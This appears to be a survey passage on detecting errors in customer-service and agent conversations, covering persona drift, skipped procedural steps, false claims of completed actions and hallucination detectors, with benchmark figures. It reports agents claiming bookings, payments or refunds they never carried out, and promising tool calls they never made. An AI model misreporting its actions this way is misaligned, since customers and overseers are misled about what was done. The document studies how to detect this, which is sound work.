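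*ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift in models from several companies during long coding sessions. A model that at first denied having preferences might later name Python as its favourite language. The drift began early, so checking only the end of a long conversation would catch it late. A single reminder restored the original persona, but tests with placebo reminders suggest that the reminder's content may not have caused the recovery.

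Asking the model about its persona is one way to look for drift without waiting for a contradiction. *SPASM* (2026) asks the model the same questions before each turn and measures how far the meaning of its answers has moved from the original ones. It does this in a separate call so that the answers don't affect the conversation. The method is easy to automate, but distance in meaning doesn't reliably indicate contradiction. For example, "I eat meat" and "I don't eat meat" may score as similar because they are about the same subject and share most of their words.

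Human ratings support using language models to compare whole systems. In *Persona-Pruner* (2026), 50 people ranked the output of five models on storyline, human-likeness and faithfulness to the character, and their average rankings correlated at 0.87 with those of two language-model judges. Deciding whether a single reply breaks a persona is much harder than ranking five models, and Abdulhai and colleagues' judge still disagreed with people on this about a quarter of the time in chit-chat.

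## Detecting skipped steps and false claims of action

A customer asks Pip, the cinema assistant, to move a booking to another night. The cinema's procedure requires Pip to ask for the booking code first, but Pip moves the tickets without asking. Everything Pip says about the film, date and price is true, so checking its statements against the database reveals no error, even though a stranger could have moved those tickets.

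Another customer asks for two seats at 7 PM, and Pip replies, "You're all booked." The film, time and price again match the database, but Pip never called the booking system, and the customer learns only on arrival that no seats were booked.

A detector can catch skipped steps only if it has access to the usual procedure, and false confirmations only if it has a record of what the system did.

### DialFork's model of a procedure

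*DialFork*, from October 2026, is a collection of simulated conversations in which a system departs from its procedure. Its researchers call this procedural hallucination, and stress that every single reply can be fluent and true while the conversation as a whole goes wrong. They write the intended procedure, or workflow, as:

W = (S, A, δ, O)

S is the set of steps in the conversation, A the set of actions the system can take, and O its objective. The function δ picks the next step from the current one and the user's latest message. DialFork's four kinds of corruption each change a different part of W. In the paper's simplified example, a customer called Mark wants to view an apartment, and the system should ask next which one.

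| Corruption | What changes | The system's next reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong workflow | The system follows a valid procedure for a different task | Starts an apartment search and asks about budget |
| Wrong choice of step | The system repeats, skips, reverses, loops or randomises steps | Announces that the viewing is booked |
| Replaced goal | The system pursues another aim, such as collecting feedback | Suggests co-living instead |
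| Conflicting instruction | The system keeps its goal but adds a competing rule, such as confirming every detail | Asks again whether the name is Mark |

The premature booking is also a false claim of action, since the system can't have booked a viewing without knowing which apartment. So DialFork doesn't separate procedural errors from false statements as cleanly as its definition suggests.

### Replaying a good conversation

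The researchers started from STAR, a 2020 collection of conversations in which people played the system and the customer. STAR includes the players' instructions and a flow chart for each of its 24 tasks, which range from booking a hotel to running a trivia quiz. The researchers gave those instructions to two agents running on the language model Gemma 4 31B and kept 2,134 conversations that followed the workflow.

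They then replayed each conversation with the same random seed, which reproduces its opening almost word for word. Just before a chosen turn, they added a hidden instruction to the system's prompt, such as to skip required steps, and let the conversation run on from there. If the system has T turns, the changes come at turns

t = 1 + round((k − 1) × T/4), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

In a conversation with eight system turns, the four positions are turns 1, 3, 5 and 7. Applying four kinds of corruption at each position gives 16 bad versions of each good conversation. Including the 2,134 originals, there are 2,134 × 17 = 36,278 conversations. The researchers chose where to put the first error, so nobody has to label it.

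Thirty volunteers judged 428 of the conversations to check that the errors appeared where they should. They first rated how well each conversation followed its procedure, without knowing how the researchers had made it. Good conversations averaged 94 out of 100, those corrupted from the first turn averaged 14, and those corrupted at the last of the four positions averaged 58. These averages exclude conversations with conflicting instructions, which don't replace the workflow. The volunteers then saw the hidden instruction and confirmed in 91% of cases that the system had acted on it. When the researchers showed them a false instruction for a good conversation, they said the system had acted on it in 8% of cases. They placed the start of the error within one system turn of the intended position in 77% of cases.

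The labels are therefore good, but precise only to about a turn. It also remains a simulation, with one model playing both parts.

### Flagging an improbable step

DialFork's live detector needs no flow chart. It learns the usual order of steps from 1,061 good conversations:

1. An encoder turns each turn into a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups turns that do the same job, such as asking for a name. Each group counts as a step.
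2. The detector counts how often each step n follows the two before it, which gives a probability p = P(nₜ | nₜ₋₂, nₜ₋₁).
3. It finds the least probable step in each good conversation and sets a threshold that only 5% of these minimums fall below.
4. In a new conversation, it flags the first turn whose p is below the threshold.

Suppose Pip's bookings nearly always go from film to time to number of seats to payment. If Pip confirms a booking straight after the time, p might be 0.002, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the detector can raise the alarm before the conversation continues.

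One variant multiplies p by the detector's confidence that it grouped the turn correctly. Another flags a sudden rise in surprise (−log p) from one turn to the next. The researchers compared these detectors with five prompted models, which read the finished conversation either with or without the workflow. The table includes three of the five models and gives errors in turns, counting both speakers.

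| Detector | Average error in turns | Bad conversations flagged | Good conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the first turn | 5.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Improbable step | 2.0 | 94% | 12% |
| Improbable step, with confidence | 1.9 | 95% | 16% |
| Sudden surprise | 2.2 | 93% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no workflow | 4.5 | 81% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no workflow | 5.9 | 73% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, no workflow | 6.5 | 72% | 20% |
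| Llama 3.3 70B, with workflow | 1.8 | 94% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with workflow | 2.1 | 93% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, with workflow | 2.6 | 97% | 82% |

The five prompted models were off by 4.5 to 6.5 turns without the workflow, hardly better than naming the first turn every time. The best was off by 1.8 turns when the workflow was provided. The models evidently could not infer the workflow from a single conversation, so a company that uses a prompted judge should include it in the prompt. All five are open models of modest size, and a leading commercial model might do better.

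An error of two turns is about one system reply, which is roughly how precise the labels are. The error was larger for conflicting instructions (4.1 turns) than for replaced goals (0.9), probably because a system that confirms every detail looks normal for a while. The simulated customers may also make detection easier, since in the paper's examples they protest as soon as something goes wrong, and a protest is itself an improbable step.

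False alarms are the larger problem. The threshold is meant to limit them to about 5% of good conversations, but the detector flagged 12% of new good conversations. If 40 of 1,000 conversations went off track, it would catch about 38 and wrongly flag about 120 others. In some of those, the customer would have taken an unusual but legitimate route.

DialFork also has measures for comparing finished conversations, for example to check whether an upgraded system still handles requests as the old one did. One of them, FlowScore, matches each turn in one conversation with the most similar turn in the other and averages the similarities in both directions. It ranked the four corrupted versions by their distance from the original with a Kendall's τ of 0.81 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. Comparing the two texts as wholes gave 0.52 to 0.75. FlowScore as tested ignores the order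 of turns, as the researchers acknowledge, so two conversations with the same steps in a different order could score as identical.

None of these methods would catch Pip's "You're all booked" if it came at the usual point in the conversation.

### How often systems claim actions they have not taken

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent booking a trip clicked the Pay button and reported seeing a message that the payment had gone through. The output it had received contained no such message. The agent then continued, assuming the payment had gone through.

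In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often agents misreport their actions on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. GPT-5 read each transcript and judged, among other things, whether the agent's claims about its actions matched the tools it had called. This table gives the share of conversations with at least one mismatch.

| Agent | Retail | Airline |
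|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3% | 4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7% | 21% |

When GPT-5 made a mistake, it typically promised an action after the customer had agreed to it and then didn't make the tool call. The researchers checked a sample of 150 of the judge's findings by hand and confirmed 89% of them. This check gives little indication of how many mismatches the judge missed. GPT-5 was also the judge, so it was grading its own conversations.

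Some of these errors occurred in conversations that τ-bench scored as successes. Depending on the agent, 27% to 78% of these successes broke at least one of the researchers' six rules, though most violations involved company policy or misreported data. In a few cases the benchmark was at fault, because the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry it out.

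Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 conversations from the benchmark's successor, with agents from eight model families. A program determines whether the task failed by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. Advani counted a failure as a "false success" if the agent's last message claimed completion, for example by announcing a refund. These 616 false successes made up 36% of failures and 6% of all conversations. The rate was about 10% of conversations in the airline and retail tasks, compared with 0.4% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani notes that whether the checking made the difference can't be determined from a single domain.

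The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks that it had. Advani's labels depend on the outcome and the wording of the last message, not on the tool log, so they also count an agent that truthfully reports cancelling the wrong flight. The figures from Cao and colleagues are therefore closer to a rate of false claims.

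### Reading the transcript for signs of failure

Prompted judges did badly on these conversations. Advani tried five models with five prompts, and the best combination had an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Giving the judge the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to treat a confident last message as evidence that the agent had finished the job, but false successes also end with a confident message.

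A small classifier that counts words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. When it flagged 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were right. Advani reports that the best judge found only 13% at the same flag rate, and concludes that the classifier finds four to eight times as many. This comparison understates the judge's performance because the two test sets differed. The published precision and recall imply that about 45% of the judge's test conversations were false successes, compared with 7% of the classifier's, so flagging 10% of the judge's set could find at most 22% of them. The difference in AUROC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

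However, the classifier only recognises the wording of conversations that tend to fail and doesn't verify anything. That wording changes from one business to another, and such classifiers scored only 0.66 to 0.70 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Advani recommends using them to choose which conversations staff should read, and checking directly against the system's state where mistakes have serious consequences.

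### Comparing the reply with the tool log

A direct check of "You're all booked for two seats at 7 PM" would go like this:

1. Find each claim of a completed action in the reply. Here it is a booking, with two seats and 7 PM as its details.
2. Look in the log for calls of that type during the conversation.
3. Discard calls that failed, timed out or never ran.
4. Compare the details of the remaining calls with the claim, and flag the reply if none of them matches.

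The log has to come from outside the language model, which could otherwise invent the evidence too. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools issues a signed receipt for each call, recording the facts the call returned. If an agent reports five results and the receipt records three, a program can find the mismatch. A claim with no receipt suggests that the agent never made the call.

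*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) presents a similar tool for general software agents. A small model picks out sentences that claim a completed action, and a program matches them to successful tool calls. On 250 prepared examples, the tool was right 93% of the time, compared with about 87% for two prompted judges. But 100 of these examples came from chats without tools, where any claim of action is false and there are no calls to match. On 60 live examples with real tool calls, it caught 25 of 26 false claims and wrongly flagged 13 of 34 good replies. At these rates, if 40 of 1,000 replies contained false claims, it would catch about 38 and raise about 370 false alarms.

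Even so, the log raised accuracy on the live examples from about 58% to 77%. The log is exact, so most of the difficulty probably lies in working out what a freely worded sentence claims, as with database lookups. For important actions, a company can avoid the problem by having a program write the confirmation, and only after the booking call has succeeded.

A check of this kind misses promises. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) describes a customer-service agent, running on Muse Glimmer 30B, that announced a look-up or validation in seven replies in a row and never called a tool. Maxwell's tool would pass a sentence such as "I'll retrieve your account details now" because it doesn't claim that an action has been completed. A detector for promises would have to wait a turn or two and then look for the call. In the same test, 45.5% of that model's customer-service conversations contained no tool call,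 while most other models had hardly any such conversations. The surrounding software may have caused this by discarding calls that the model did make. That would make no difference to the customer, but the developer would need to fix the software rather than the model.

### Hallucination or failure to follow instructions

Researchers don't agree on what "procedural hallucination" covers. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) apply it to skipped steps, reordered steps and claims of steps that never happened. By that definition, it made up 38.5% of the failures they found in 225 records of industrial maintenance agents. This figure can't be compared with results on DialFork, because DialFork's definition centres on the order of steps.

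The case for calling a skipped step a hallucination is that instructions are part of the model's input, just like a database entry, so acting against them is also unfaithful. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) take this view in *MIRAGE-Bench*, counting actions that violate the task's instructions as hallucinations. But they also say that a hallucinated action must result from invented or misread information, and that bad planning or missing knowledge can lead to actions that are merely wrong. A transcript seldom shows which of these causes made Pip skip the booking code.

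Liu and colleagues use a narrower definition of hallucination that requires a false picture of the world. Under this definition, Pip's "You're all booked" is a hallucination, but its failure to ask about the code is not.

Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *TOD-ProcBench*, test whether models can spot replies that violate written instructions, though they don't call these replies hallucinations. They altered customer-service instructions, had a language model rewrite good replies to fit the altered version, and kept 1,982 of the rewritten replies and an equal number of good ones. Given the relevant instruction, six models from 2025 or earlier were right 68% to 76% of the time in English, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the violations are also false statements. For example, one reply tells the customer 11 days when the instructions say that orders take up to 7.

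The narrower definition of hallucination works better here too. A false claim of action is a hallucination under almost any definition because it misstates what happened. A skipped step need not misstate anything, so "failure to follow the procedure" describes it more accurately. DialFork supports this distinction, since its systems deviated by following a hidden instruction rather than by fabricating information.

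The distinction also affects the remedy. A company can enforce its most important steps in software, so that the booking system refuses to move tickets without a valid code. Pip could still skip the question and tell the customer that the tickets had moved, but that claim would be false, and the company could detect it by checking the log.

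## Whether detectors work on errors that arise naturally

A check against a tool log works the same way however the error arose. A trained detector depends on its examples, and most of the training errors described so far, along with many of the test errors, were inserted on purpose. A deployed system makes mistakes that nobody planned, and there are signs that detectors do worse on unfamiliar errors. Xie and colleagues' detectors lost accuracy when a different model wrote the errors, and a detector trained on DECODE's human-written contradictions did little better than guessing on contradictions that some chatbots produced themselves.

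### Natural errors and inserted ones

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 responses from six language models from 2023. The models answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, described restaurants and bars from database records and customer reviews, and summarised news. They were not asked to make mistakes, and human annotators found hallucinations in 43% of the responses. None of the responses is part of a conversation, but the restaurant descriptions resemble those a booking system produces from a database record.

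*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, October 2026) combines RAGTruth's test responses with five other hand-labelled collections. Its 6,461 responses include answers, summaries, biographies and translations. The errors are again natural, but there is no dialogue. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on the output of recent open models across 17 datasets. One dataset, CoQA, is conversational, with a series of questions about a passage. The errors are natural, but GPT-4o mini rather than people labelled them.

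*K-FinHallu* (May 2026) consists entirely of multi-turn dialogue about Korean finance, but language models inserted its errors. Most of the recent evidence on natural errors therefore comes from outside dialogue.

### Detectors trained on RAGTruth

Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on the RAGTruth responses outside the test set. Two later detectors used the same training data. LettuceDetect is an encoder that classifies each word separately, and its larger version has 396 million weights. RAG-HAT is a version of Llama 3 8B that also describes the errors it finds.

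Vukovic and colleagues compare these three with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and TeQHallu, their own method, which builds a database from the source. The table gives F1 for each task as a percentage. The last two columns and the always-flag baseline are derived from the published scores, which imply that about 35% of the 2,700 test responses are hallucinated.

| Detector | Questions | Restaurant descriptions | News summaries | Hallucinated responses flagged | Good responses flagged |
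|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 46 | 85 | 54 | 95% | 48% |
| TeQHallu, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 | 88 | 67 | 89% | 24% |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 68 | 88 | 59 | 81% | 13% |
| LettuceDetect, large | 70 | 89 | 60 | 78% | 10% |
| RAG-HAT | 75 | 92 | 68 | 81% | 6% |
| Always flag | 30 | 78 | 37 | 100% | 100% |

The fine-tuned detectors missed more hallucinations than the prompted model but raised far fewer false alarms. A newer prompted model might do better, though gpt-6-sol also raised many false alarms in the similar test described earlier. Training on natural errors evidently helps when the test responses come from the same models and tasks as the training data.

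Finding the exact words that are wrong is harder than judging whether a response contains a hallucination. Niu and colleagues report that their detector's F1 was 79 for classifying whole responses but 53 for marking the hallucinated text. The F1 of a prompted GPT-4 Turbo fell from 63 to 28, because only 18% of the text it marked was hallucinated. Repairing replies by deleting whatever it marked would mostly remove good text.

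### The same detectors on unfamiliar data

SHAM-Bench tests whether this advantage holds on other data. The table gives F1 for marking words and sentences, averaged over six tasks, and then F1 for marking words in two collections of summaries. Two of the seven detectors judge only whole sentences.

| Detector | Training errors | Words | Sentences | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
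| GPT-5 mini, prompted | None | 0.498 | 0.691 | 0.541 | 0.387 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth | Natural | 0.518 | 0.638 | 0.835 | 0.323 |
| LettuceDetect, large | Natural | 0.482 | 0.638 | 0.695 | 0.307 |
| FAVA | Synthetic | 0.381 | 0.540 | 0.761 | 0.310 |
| PsiloQA | Synthetic | 0.239 | 0.484 | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| MiniCheck | Synthetic | – | 0.632 | – | – |
| AlignScore | Several datasets | – | 0.595 | – | – |

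The fine-tuned Llama 2 13B has the highest word-level average, but 41% of SHAM-Bench comes from RAGTruth, the dataset it was trained on. On FaithBench, which is also a set of summaries, GPT-5 mini did better. Huang and Lane conclude that prompted models with reasoning are more robust across tasks. So training on natural errors is not enough unless they come from a source similar to the one the detector will be used on.

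The RAGTruth scores also need careful reading because a detector can score high by marking nothing, the reverse of the always-flag problem. Huang and Lane appear to calculate F1 for each response and then average, with a good response scoring 1 if the detector marks nothing in it. About 77% of the RAGTruth summaries are good, so a detector that never marked anything would score about 0.77. LettuceDetect scores less than that, and the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B only slightly more.

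The share of errors in the training data also affects how often a detector flags errors. In PsiloQA's training data, 96% of the examples contained hallucinations, and the detector flagged nearly everything. The Llama 2 detector was trained on summaries with few errors, and it flagged too little in a collection where 91% of the summaries had errors. Huang and Lane recommend training data that includes enough examples of rare errors but keeps the error rate expected in use, or explicitly allows for it. Most of the synthetic datasets described earlier have a far higher error rate than a working booking system would.

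Written-out reasoning made the largest difference for prompted models. It raised the word-level F1 of Qwen3 4B, a small model, from 0.298 to 0.442. The scores imply that reasoning reduced the share of good responses in which the model marked an error from 87% to 33%.

### Reading the model's internal states

Some detectors examine the numbers that a language model computes internally while writing a reply, rather than the reply's wording, in the hope that these numbers differ when the model invents something. Such detectors need access to the model's internals, so they cannot be used with most commercial models.

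Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, re-examined several of these methods on RAGTruth. One of them, ReDeEP, estimates how much a model draws on the supplied text and how much on what it learned in training. Versions of ReDeEP had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.75 on responses by Llama 2 7B. The researchers then wrote a rule that flags every restaurant description and nothing else, which scored 0.71.

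The rule works because Llama 2 7B made errors in 86% of its restaurant descriptions but in only about half of its other responses. Within the restaurant descriptions alone, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The prompts for that task contained records in a distinctive format, and a simple classifier could identify these prompts perfectly from the model's internal state. A detector could therefore score well overall by recognising the task instead of detecting errors.

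When Dubanowska and colleagues moved five detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.55. They tested fairly small, older models, and they acknowledge that a future method might transfer better. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use such a detector on a new system.

OpenHalDet makes internal states look more useful. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on them, had an average AUROC of 0.76 on the output of Qwen3 8B, the highest of the detectors tested. It reached 0.90 when predicting whether a tool call was wrong, a task close to a booking system's work. However, SAPLMA was trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on another part of the same dataset, so these scores don't conflict with the failure to transfer.

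On the conversational dataset CoQA, the best detection method for Qwen3 8B was asking the model whether its own answer was correct. This scored 0.75, compared with 0.71 for SAPLMA and 0.55 for the inference version of SelfCheckGPT. With Llama 3.2 3B, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.69 and asking the model scored 0.71. Li and colleagues found no family of detectors that was best for every task and model.

Detectors have particular difficulty with errors that a model makes confidently. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* traces some of these errors to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on misleading patterns, and reports that detection gets worse as those patterns become stronger.

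### Multi-turn conversations about finance

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) built the conversations in *K-FinHallu* by having one copy of GPT-4o play the customer and another answer from financial documents. GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash then changed a few words in one reply, such as a loan limit. The researchers also replaced some good replies with unnecessary refusals, and removed the supporting passage from others so that the assistant should have refused. People checked and corrected the test set, which has 404 good and 404 hallucinated samples.

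Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best prompted detector, with an F1 of 0.86. It caught 84% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 11% of the good replies. GPT-5 caught 78% with about the same rate of false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly every reply and had an F1 of 0.67, the same as flagging all of them would give.

Fine-tuning made a small model much more accurate. Cho and colleagues asked detectors to classify each reply as a good answer, a hallucination, an unnecessary refusal or a justified refusal. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 69% to 90%, while GPT-5 scored 86%. Each training example included a short explanation of its label, and when Qwen3 8B was trained without these explanations, its accuracy was 82%. However, GPT-4o inserted the training errors by the same method used for half of the test errors, so the fine-tuned model had already seen errors of that kind.

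How hard the errors were to detect also depended on which model wrote them. GPT-5 caught 82% of the irrelevant replies from GPT-4o but only 41% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o tended to drift off topic, while Gemini picked a true fact from the same document that answered a different question. In one case, the customer asks when monitoring of a new rule begins, and the reply gives the date the regulation takes effect.

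GPT-5 also did poorly on justified refusals, recognising only 35% of them, while the fine-tuned model recognised 85%. GPT-5 often treated an admission that the documents lacked the answer as an error. A company that blocked such replies would push its system towards guessing.

Cho and colleagues compared the errors they inserted into their test set with those of a real financial chatbot. Experts confirmed 224 hallucinations among the chatbot responses they inspected in detail. Of these, 37% were unsupported additions and 20% were contradictions, compared with 19% and 39% in the test set. The test set therefore contains too few of the errors that customers were most likely to meet. Detectors were also generally worse at catching unsupported additions than contradictions.

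### When only a few replies are false

As earlier examples have shown, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if errors are rare. With a base rate p, a recall r and a share f of good replies wrongly flagged, the general formula is:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose 3% of replies are false, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. In 1,000 replies, 30 are false and the detector catches 27. It also flags 97 of the 970 good replies, so only 27 of its 124 flags (22%) are right. For half of the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than 2.8% of good replies.

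At the same base rate, if the detectors tested on RAGTruth kept their test performance, 28% of RAG-HAT's flags would be correct, compared with 19% of LettuceDetect's and 6% of those from the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Little public information exists on how often deployed systems hallucinate. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 808 free responses to the finance questions, and another model flagged 35 of them (4.3%) as containing false, unsupported or irrelevant content. The error rate was 35% when unnecessary refusals and answers that should have been refusals were also counted.

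An estimated 21.9% of the deployed chatbot's responses were hallucinated. Human assessors had marked 960 of 2,265 responses as containing some kind of error, and experts inspected 434 of these and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. The estimate assumes that the other marked responses were hallucinated at the same rate and that the unmarked ones contained no hallucinations. At that base rate, 72% of the example detector's flags would be correct instead of 22%. A company needs to know its base rate before it decides what a flag should trigger.

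If 3% of replies are false, blocking every reply the detector flags would stop 97 good replies along with 27 false ones. If the detector's errors are independent, a conversation with ten good replies has a 65% chance of at least one interruption. Blocking is hard to justify when the user is asking about parking, but it may be worthwhile just before a payment or a cancellation, where a mistake does much more harm than a delay.

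A false alarm does less harm when the system rewrites a flagged response, because the customer still gets an answer. Niu and colleagues tested a simple version in which their detector chose between responses by two models. With Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the hallucination rate was 52% when picking at random and 41% when picking the response in which the detector marked fewer errors. Accepting only responses with no marked errors cut the rate to 19%, but left 122 of the 450 prompts without an answer. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the rate fell from 9.8% to 4.8%, and only two prompts went unanswered.

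Rewriting can also introduce errors. In the example, if each new reply has the same 3% chance of being false, rewriting all 124 flagged replies would produce about 4 false ones. With the 3 that the detector missed, about 7 false replies would remain instead of 30. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, since a system that misreads a record once may well misread it again.

If flagged replies are sent to a person, the reviewer would read 124 replies to find 27 errors, which is far better than reading all 1,000. This is manageable if the review happens later, to find problems for the developers to fix. During a live conversation, however, a customer has to wait for each of the 124. A company could set a low threshold for later review and a higher one for interrupting the customer.

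### Uncertain labels and old models

All of these measurements depend on correct labels. Two people labelled each RAGTruth response, and they agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and 78.8% of the exact passages. A third reviewer settled the larger differences. If the two labellers each flagged 43% of the responses, their agreement on whole responses corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.83, well above the 0.58 for Zhang and colleagues' annotators.

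Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a hallucination. If a restaurant's record leaves the WiFi entry blank, a description that says there is no WiFi could be a reasonable reading or an invention. Niu and colleagues count it as a hallucination, and they also count true details that the source lacks. They give each kind its own tag, so a company with a different standard can exclude them.

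Labels can also be wrong. In SHAM-Bench, GPT-5 mini missed 2,524 of the 10,066 passages that people had marked as hallucinated. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of those misses as labelling errors, which would mean about 16% of all the marked passages contain no hallucination. This figure is only a rough guide, because nobody checked the classifications by hand and two models from one company may make the same mistakes.

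Wrong labels distort a detector's measured performance most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose annotators find all 30 hallucinated replies in a set of 1,000 but also mislabel 2% of the good ones, or about 19 replies. A detector that made no mistakes would flag only 30 of the 49 replies labeled as hallucinated, so its recall would appear to be 61%.

Another problem is that many of the test responses come from small or outdated models. GPT-4 hallucinated in 14% of its RAGTruth responses and Mistral 7B in 66%. Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B produced 89% of the hallucinated responses in RAGTruth, so detectors trained on it have mostly learned those models' mistakes. In SHAM-Bench, 38% of the responses come from a 2021 collection whose systems predate current language models. Niu and colleagues found obvious errors easier to detect than subtle ones. If newer models make fewer obvious errors,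 detectors will have lower recall on their responses than on the older data.

A company can test a detector on a random sample of its own system's recent replies. Labelling 1,000 replies would cost about $200 at the price Zhang and colleagues paid. If 3% of replies contain errors, though, the sample would include only about 30 errors. A detector that caught 27 of them would have a measured recall of 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%.
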